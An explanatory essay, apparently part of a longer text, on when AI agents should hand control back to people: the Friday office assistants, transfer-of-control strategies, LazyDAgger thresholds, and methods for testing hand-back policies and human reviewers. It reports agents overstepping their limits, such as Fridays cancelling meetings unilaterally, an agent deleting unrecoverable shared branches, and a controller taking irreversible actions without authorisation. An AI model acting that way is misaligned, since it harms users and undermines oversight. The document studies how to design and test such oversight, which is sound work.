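An agent whose question goes unanswered can keep waiting, move to a safe state, take a reversible step, or decide by itself. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes what happened when software office assistants chose badly among these options. The assistants, each called Friday, rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California in 2000.

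The first version learned from examples when to ask its user. Having asked, it waited indefinitely, so colleagues sat in a meeting room with no idea whether the user was coming. The researchers then added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday decided alone. This improved matters, but the new version still made serious mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
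- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after the time limit had run out.

The time limit did not account for how good Friday's own decision was likely to be. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of moves. They write H when the human has control, A when the agent decides, and D for a change that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. The failed rule was H(5)A, in which the agent asks the user, waits five minutes and then decides. In a longer strategy, HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting, gives the user more time to answer, and then decides.

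The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user is to answer at each moment, and how much harm the delay does. The agent should take control back when the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. Suppose the user's decision would save ten minutes of work compared with the agent's, the user takes five minutes to answer on average, and each minute of waiting loses one minute of work. The expected loss is then five minutes, so the agent should wait. Once six colleagues are sitting in the meeting room, each minute of waiting loses six minutes of work, so the expected loss rises to 30 minutes and the agent should decide.

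If each minute of delay does the same harm and the chance of an answer in any minute stays constant, the expected harm from further waiting never changes. An agent that was right to start waiting should then wait until the user answers, and a time limit makes its decisions worse. In practice, though, a long silence often means that the user is away, which makes an answer less likely. Friday agents could also expect very different delays: about five minutes when a message appeared on the user's workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days if the question was whether to give a talk.

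The table shows the value that the researchers' model gave to four strategies, in arbitrary units.

| | Decide alone | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small meeting, user in the office** | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| **Small meeting, user away from the department** | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| **Large meeting, user away from the department** | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

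The losses from waiting are enormous because they are assumed to grow exponentially, so only the ranking of the strategies is meaningful. Asking first helps a lot when the user is likely to answer, but not at all in the last row. Postponing is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because the extra time achieves nothing if the chance is very low, and the user would have answered anyway if it is very high.

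The redesigned Fridays planned ahead with these costs and probabilities. They could not postpone a meeting more than three times, and users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four mistakes, though it sometimes asked a few minutes too early. The evidence comes from about ten users over several months, with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

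The right fallback depends on what happens while the agent does nothing. A car at speed needs someone or something to steer it until it stops. A coding agent can often end its run, as Claude Code does when repeated blocks leave it needing approval and it has no way to reach a person. The user loses some hours of work but can restart the task in the morning. If the agent has a reversible option, such as saving its changes on a separate branch for review, the user can lose less work. The agent shouldn't treat silence as approval for an action that nobody can undo.

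### When to ask during a task

Ending a run is harmless only if the work is in a usable state. Suppose an agent is renaming a field that 12 programs read from a shared database. All the programs work before it starts and after it finishes. But if it stops to ask a question after updating the database and six of the programs, the other six fail until someone answers. If that takes all night, the failures could do more harm than choosing a wrong name or keeping the old one.

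The best time to ask is often before the first change, because the user has just given the instruction and is probably still there, and no work is wasted if they say no. The agent can also find out whether anyone will be available later. If not, it can agree with the user beforehand how to handle foreseeable problems, or leave out the risky part.

But an agent can't ask everything at the start, because it finds many gaps, like those in HiL-Bench's database tasks, only when it inspects the data. One remedy is to investigate before changing anything. An agent can read all 12 programs, discover that two belong to another team, and ask about those before it edits the first file.

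Checkpoints are a good time to ask questions that arise from the work itself, such as which of two designs the user prefers. The best checkpoints come when the files are consistent and the tests pass, so a long wait does no harm. The agent can also work on something unrelated until the answer arrives.

Some problems only appear in the middle of a step. If continuing could cause irreparable damage, the agent should ask at once. Otherwise, it should usually finish or undo the current group of changes before asking. Many databases make undoing easy because they can treat several changes as one transaction and cancel all of them if any fails. The agent should make a separate check immediately before an irreversible action, even if the user approved the plan, because it may have learned something since then.

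The United Nations regulation treats lane changes in a similar way. A system that can change lanes should aim not to start a lane change if it knows that a transition demand will occur during the manoeuvre. The driver then takes over a car travelling steadily in its lane rather than one halfway into another.

### What a request should contain

A driver can see the road, but someone who returns to a coding agent after an hour may remember little about the task. A request that shows only a raw command leaves them to reconstruct the rest. To be answerable quickly, it should state:

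- the decision that the agent needs, and why it can't make it alone
- what it has already changed, including anything half-finished
- the options, with their likely results and whether the user could reverse them
- when it needs the answer, and what it will do if none comes

In the branch deletion from Anthropic's incident log, the agent could have explained that its pattern matched branches on the shared server as well as on the user's machine, and that it couldn't restore the shared ones. It could have asked whether to delete only the local copies, and said it would leave the server alone until the user replied. The user could have answered in a few seconds without reading the command.

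Extra detail takes time to read, so the agent should put the decision first and make the evidence easy to inspect, for example by linking to the list of branches.

### Two thresholds for returning control

Once a person has taken over, the system needs a rule for when the agent resumes. The simplest rule uses the same threshold for handing control to the person and for returning it to the agent, but if the signal hovers near that threshold, control passes back and forth and the person has to reorient themselves each time.

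Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, saw this in SafeDAgger, which predicts how far the robot's action would be from the person's and uses one threshold for both decisions. LazyDAgger makes two changes:

- The robot hands over when the predicted gap between the two actions reaches a threshold, β_H. It resumes only when the gap falls below a second, lower threshold, β_R.
- While the person is in control, the system knows what they actually did. It therefore measures the gap directly instead of predicting it.

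Engineers call the space between two such thresholds a hysteresis band. A thermostat uses one when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't switch every few seconds around 20. In two of the three simulated walking and running tasks, β_H was 0.005 of the largest possible gap and β_R was a tenth of that. In the third, β_R was half β_H.

The table shows one invented signal, in thousandths of the largest possible gap. For simplicity, the predicted and measured gaps are equal and don't depend on who is in control.

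| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **One threshold (5)** | Robot | Person | Robot | Person | Robot | Person | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| **Two thresholds (5 and 0.5)** | Robot | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Robot |

With one threshold, control changes hands six times and the person acts for three steps, compared with two changes and eight steps with two thresholds. In the two-threshold case, the measured gap drops below 0.5 at step 9, so the robot resumes at step 10. If each change takes L steps, the total human time is 6L + 3 steps with one threshold and 2L + 8 with two. Two thresholds therefore save human time if a change takes longer than 1.25 steps.

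In the three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger switched control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger. Its total burden was lower in the first task however long a switch took, but in the second and third only if each switch took more than 4.3 and 7.6 steps, respectively. The supervisor in these tests was a program. LazyDAgger also added random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot would see more varied situations, so the results can't be attributed to the lower threshold alone.

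In a test with a real robot, the robot had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, and a person could help by choosing where to pick it up and pull. With LazyDAgger's rule, the robot succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with 21 switches, compared with 2 of 10 and 53 switches for SafeDAgger, though the person took 43 actions instead of 34. Hoque and colleagues set β_R equal to β_H here, so there was no band between the thresholds. The improvement must therefore have come from measuring the gap instead of predicting it, which stopped the robot from resuming too early. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't ask for help when it should have, which no rule for resuming could have prevented.

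The researchers tuned both thresholds by hand, repeating the experiment for each setting, which took extra supervisor time. The results were less sensitive to β_R than to β_H, so a designer may not need to tune β_R precisely. ThriftyDAgger later kept the idea of a stricter rule for resuming, but added an estimate of risk.

Under Regulation 157, the lane-keeping system can start again only when the driver deliberately activates it, and after a minimum risk manoeuvre the driver must first restart the engine. This adds little work for the driver because a car needs to hand over only occasionally, whereas a robot in training may do so dozens of times.

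A language agent usually resumes as soon as it gets an answer, but the user may have edited files or run commands in the meantime. An agent that continues from its old record could overwrite that work. It should therefore check the current state before its next action, and ask again if its plan no longer fits.

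## Testing a hand-back policy

Once a person takes over from an agent, nobody sees what the agent would have done, so a tester can't tell a needed hand-back from a false alarm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court, so the records cover only released defendants. An agent's logs likewise contain results only for the actions it took alone, which should be the safer ones if its hand-back trigger works at all.

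### Recovering the missing comparison

For a single decision, a tester can record what the agent was about to do and check afterwards whether it was right. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to programs that classify cases and pass some of them to a person. On a set of posts that might contain hate speech, people were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the program on the 10% of cases it passed to them, which raised accuracy over all cases by about 3 points. On images of galaxies, passing more than 30% of cases to people made the results worse, because the program was better at the task than they were.

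When the agent's answers to the cases it handed to a human are unavailable, the tester can compare cases just above and just below the threshold. If an agent hands over cases when its estimated chance of error exceeds 5%, cases at 4.9% and 5.1% should be similar except for who decided them. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of handing over cases far from the threshold, and it requires many cases close to it. Palomba and colleagues used this method on real data, and most of their estimates were not statistically significant.

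An agent's action is harder to score than a label, because its effect depends on what the agent does next. One solution is to copy the whole environment and let the agent continue. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a simulated setting in which agents use tools and talk to a user. They saved the state at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each available option: ask the user, search for information, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. In each copy, the agent had to take that option for one turn, then finished the task as usual. This gave 3,115 outcomes, about three per decision point.

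A single replay of each option is not enough to identify the best one. When the researchers replayed each option three times, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points (48%). Good single decisions also don't guarantee a good policy. The researchers trained a controller on the results to choose the agent's next option. When it stayed active throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the average task score by 0.07. When it permanently returned control after choosing the same option three times in a row, it overrode the agent at 23% of decision points and raised the score by 0.03.

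Replaying every option also takes many runs. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) replaces some of the replays with a predictor and uses a randomised correction for the predictor's errors. Other tests need no new runs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not* that if a person only accepts or rejects finished work, a tester can apply any number of thresholds to the same saved runs. If the person's answer would change the agent's later steps, the tester has to run or simulate the task again for each policy.

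A real traffic situation can't be rerun, so Waymo simulated what its cars would have done if their operators hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the cars drove with a trained operator at the wheel. For each takeover, the researchers ran the car's software onwards from that moment and checked whether the car's simulated path crossed anyone else's recorded path. They found 29 contacts that would probably have happened without the operator, in addition to the 18 that did happen. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but few takeovers had been for safety reasons.

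The result depends on how the simulation treats other road users. Suppose the car begins to brake for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps going. In the simulation nobody takes over, so the car brakes, and the car behind hits it because it repeats its recorded path. A real driver would have slowed down. Waymo therefore modelled the reactions of other road users wherever paths crossed. Its model gave only one reaction to each situation, so if that reaction was quicker than some drivers would manage, the simulation would have missed collisions.

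Models that generate video of a drive can introduce a different error by leaving out events that really happened. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave two such models the start of a recorded drive and an action the car had not taken. The resulting video could look plausible but omit another car that had pulled out of a side street in the real drive, because the models had not received the rest of the recording. A tester who relied on that video might count a necessary takeover as a false alarm. Supplying the rest of the recording restored much of what was missing.

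If mistakes are easy to undo, the tester can let the agent continue without help after a random share of its requests, say a tenth, and observe the real outcomes instead of simulating them. However, this only covers the kinds of action where failing to hand back control matters least.

### Reviewing what the agent did alone

None of this reveals the errors for which the agent never asked for help. Someone has to look for those among the actions it took alone, and checking too few of them makes a trigger look much better than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example:

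| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scan abnormal** | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| **Scan normal** | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Doctors took biopsies from most of the patients the scan had flagged, but from only a tenth of the others. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan had flagged 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. If the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, the scan had flagged about 67 of 117 cancers among all patients, a recall of 57%.

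When reviewers find few misses, one more or one fewer can change the corrected figure substantially. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the estimated recall would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. An agent's misses may be much rarer. If one in 1,000 of the actions it takes alone is an error, a reviewer who checks 500 at random has a 61% chance of finding none. A reviewer who finds none still can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.6%.

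Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by checking more of the actions that scored just below the threshold. They then have to weight each result to account for how heavily they sampled its group. They should also check some actions with very low risk scores, because an overconfident agent's mistakes will be there.

### Measures that disagree

Suppose an agent working alone would fail 100 of 1,000 tasks. With a low threshold, it asks for help on 200 tasks, including 80 it would have failed. With a high threshold, it asks on 60, including 50 it would have failed. Each request takes two minutes, and we assume for now that the person's help always prevents the failure.

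| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Success alone** | 90% | 90% |
| **Success with help** | 98% | 95% |
| **Precision** | 40% | 83% |
| **Recall** | 80% | 50% |
| **F1** | 53% | 63% |
| **Share of tasks handled alone** | 80% | 94% |
| **Error rate on those tasks** | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| **Total cost if an error takes 40 minutes to repair** | 1,200 minutes | 2,120 minutes |
| **Total cost if an error takes 4 minutes to repair** | 480 minutes | 320 minutes |

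Success alone can't distinguish the two policies because it doesn't count requests for help. Success with help favours the low threshold, but an agent that asked about every task would score 100%. Precision favours one policy and recall the other. The total time spent on requests and repairs gives a clear answer once the designer knows how long a repair takes relative to a request. The low threshold is better if an error takes more than about nine minutes to repair, and the high one is better if it takes less. If the person caught only half of the errors, the break-even point would double to about 19 minutes.

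F1 favours the high threshold however much time an error wastes, because for a given number of hits, one more false alarm lowers the score as much as one more miss. Ask-F1, which Trinh and colleagues use in HiL-Bench, has the same property if each useful question fills one gap. But if an error wastes 40 minutes, a miss wastes 38 minutes more than a hit, while a false alarm wastes two. A version of F1 that counted each miss as 19 false alarms would give the low threshold 76% and the high one 51%. A company choosing a threshold for an agent that makes payments shouldn't use the unweighted score.

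An agent can usually lower its error rate on the tasks it handles alone by asking for help more often, so that error rate is meaningful only alongside the share of tasks it handles alone. A tester should therefore vary the threshold for asking and plot one against the other. The curve can reveal differences between agents with nearly the same overall accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly by itself and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%, presumably because its wrong answers were easier to identify.

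If unfinished tasks count as errors, total cost also avoids the flaw in Fleet-DAgger's return on human effort, which can favour a fleet that does very little. But an average can hide rare disasters, so testers should report irreversible errors separately. In Liu and colleagues' work, the controller that raised task scores also led to more irreversible actions without the required authorisation.

Testers also need to measure timing separately, as in the test of Reward-DAgger's gate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that handing over may become less valuable as side effects build up, so a tester can record how much time remained before the first irreversible step when the agent handed over control.

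### YRC-Bench

A designer who doesn't yet know how heavily to penalize asking for help can test a policy under a range of penalties. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called YRC-Bench, short for Yield and Request Control. At every step, a policy decides whether the agent or an expert acts, so the agent can take control back as well as give it up. The 19 environments include mazes, video games and simulated robot arms.

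For each step the expert takes, the benchmark subtracts α times the expert's average reward per step. There is no penalty for help at α = 0, while at α = 1 a policy that leaves the whole task to the expert earns about nothing. The benchmark plots the policy's reward for values of α between 0 and 1, and the score is the area under that curve. In the invented example below, a task has 100 steps, the expert would earn 10 points, and the agent alone would earn 5.

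| | Reward at α = 0 | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert acts at every step** | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Agent acts at every step** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Expert acts at 40 steps** | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Sharing the work between the agent and the expert gives the largest area under the curve. But the expert should do everything when help is free, and the agent should do everything when the cost of help is at its maximum. The area weights every cost equally, so a designer who knows the real cost should look at the curve at that cost instead.

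The agents train on one set of tasks without access to the expert, then face harder or unfamiliar tasks in the test. Choosing a threshold from the training tasks is hard because the agent has mastered them and rarely needs help. Danesh and colleagues therefore trained a weakened copy of each agent. For the robot arms, the copy learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The researchers had the copy work on the training tasks with the original agent as its expert, and picked the threshold that gave the best score.

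In most environments, choosing the threshold on this stand-in worked about as well as choosing it on the real test tasks. But the method requires an estimate of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't make a suitable copy.

To estimate the best possible score, they also trained an "oracle" policy by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the real expert, which no designer could do before deployment. They compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three of the 19 environments. In several environments, asking for help at random, at a rate tuned on the weakened copy, beat more sophisticated methods. In all five robot tasks, even the weakest version of the oracle scored at least 13% higher than the best ordinary method, and in one task 40% higher. Generating policies the oracle's way improved scores substantially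 in 10 environments, so the ordinary methods' main weakness was probably their reliance on simple rules such as a single threshold.

Simple confidence rules clearly beat novelty detection in 10 of the 19 environments. These rules hand over control when, for example, the agent's most likely action has a low probability or its two most likely actions are nearly tied. The only type of novelty detector tested was Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and measures how far away a new one lands. It ran with default settings. The paper's appendix also describes it as handing over when the anomaly score is low, the reverse of the rule in the main text. If the code followed the appendix, the detector triggered handovers in familiar states. The result is therefore weak evidence against novelty signals in general, and it doesn't cover ensembles.

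### Simulated helpers

YRC-Bench and HiL-Bench both use simulated helpers, which make tests cheap and repeatable. But these helpers rarely make mistakes, answer without delay and never tire, however many questions they get, so tests that use them favour policies that ask for help often.

In the earlier example, a perfect helper raised success to 98% with the low threshold and 95% with the high one. Suppose instead that the person stops 17% of errors in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, as in Anthropic's trial with paid testers. If the real errors are spread evenly across the requests, the person catches about 6 errors in 200 requests with the low threshold and between 7 and 8 in 60 with the high one. Both policies then succeed on about 91% of tasks, but the low threshold takes more than three times as much of the person's time.

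A tester can make a simulated helper imperfect by adding delays, wrong answers and silences, and by having it catch a smaller share of the agent's mistakes as requests accumulate. This is an easy way to rule out policies that work only with an ideal helper, but the tester still has to observe people to set realistic delays and error rates.

### Planted hazards

Dangerous actions are too rare in real use for a tester to measure how often a reviewer stops them, so the tester can plant some. To test the reviewer, the tester can plant a request to delete a database among the agent's real requests. To test the whole system, the tester can set traps in the agent's working environment, such as a junk folder that contains the only copy of a password file. If the trigger pauses the agent at 80% of these traps and the reviewer refuses half of the flagged actions, the system catches only 40% of the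 traps.

Airports have long tested screeners with threat image projection. The software adds recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of passengers' bags, and the screeners then find out whether they spotted them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

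These rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, their ratings marked 34% as unrealistic. Some showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. Even so, screeners who find more planted threats also do better in certification tests, so the method is useful for comparing people or working conditions.

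Planted requests should resemble mistakes the agent actually makes, such as deleting slightly more than it should, and approving one must have no effect. Planting them also changes the detection rate being measured, because people detect a higher share of threats when threats are more common. If a company plants a hazard in every twentieth request for a month and then stops, its reviewers may catch fewer real hazards afterwards. That is a reason to keep planting them at a steady, low rate.

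The method requires deceiving reviewers, if only for a few seconds. Employers can make this fairer by telling reviewers beforehand that some requests will be fake, and by revealing each fake right after the reviewer answers. The warning may make reviewers more alert than usual, but secret tests could destroy their trust, and the system depends on their judgement. Employers should also be slow to judge individuals by the results, because a reviewer who stops 10 of 20 planted hazards could have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

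### A test protocol

A convincing test of a hand-back policy would follow these steps:

1. Fix the costs before seeing any results. The people who will answer the requests and repair the errors should estimate how long each takes, with separate figures for errors that nobody can undo. A designer who chooses the cost ratio afterwards could make either policy in the earlier example win.

2. Set the thresholds on separate data. Chatrath and colleagues choose the cheapest policy that meets the target on one set of cases, freeze it and test it on another. Old incidents that engineers have already used to improve the agent don't belong in the second set. For this reason, Schwall and colleagues simulated each takeover with the software that the car had been running at the time. Newer software had benefited from the lessons of those same takeovers.

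3. Report the full curve from never asking to always asking, and mark the chosen threshold on it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends counting human queries and elapsed time, and comparing the mixed system with people working alone and with full automation. The results from YRC-Bench suggest adding an agent that asks at random equally often.

4. Include real people over long sessions. They should work for several hours on more than one day, with their usual other tasks and a few planted hazards. The tester should report how the catch rate changes over the session and how long the slowest answers take, as well as the averages.

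5. Test under change, for example with new tools, reworded instructions and users who want different things. Liu and colleagues varied how many repeated choices their controller could make before it returned control. On familiar types of task, limits of two, three and four improved the score about equally, by 0.035 to 0.038. On new types, the gains were 0.036, 0.023 and 0.004, so a designer who had picked four would have lost nearly all the benefit.

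6. Repeat the test after each model update. The new model may fail on different tasks, and a stated confidence of 90% may no longer mean the same thing. Saved runs from the old model can't show this, so the tester has to collect new ones and set the thresholds again. The tests with people need repeating too, because a better agent gives its reviewers fewer real errors to find, and they may become worse at finding them.
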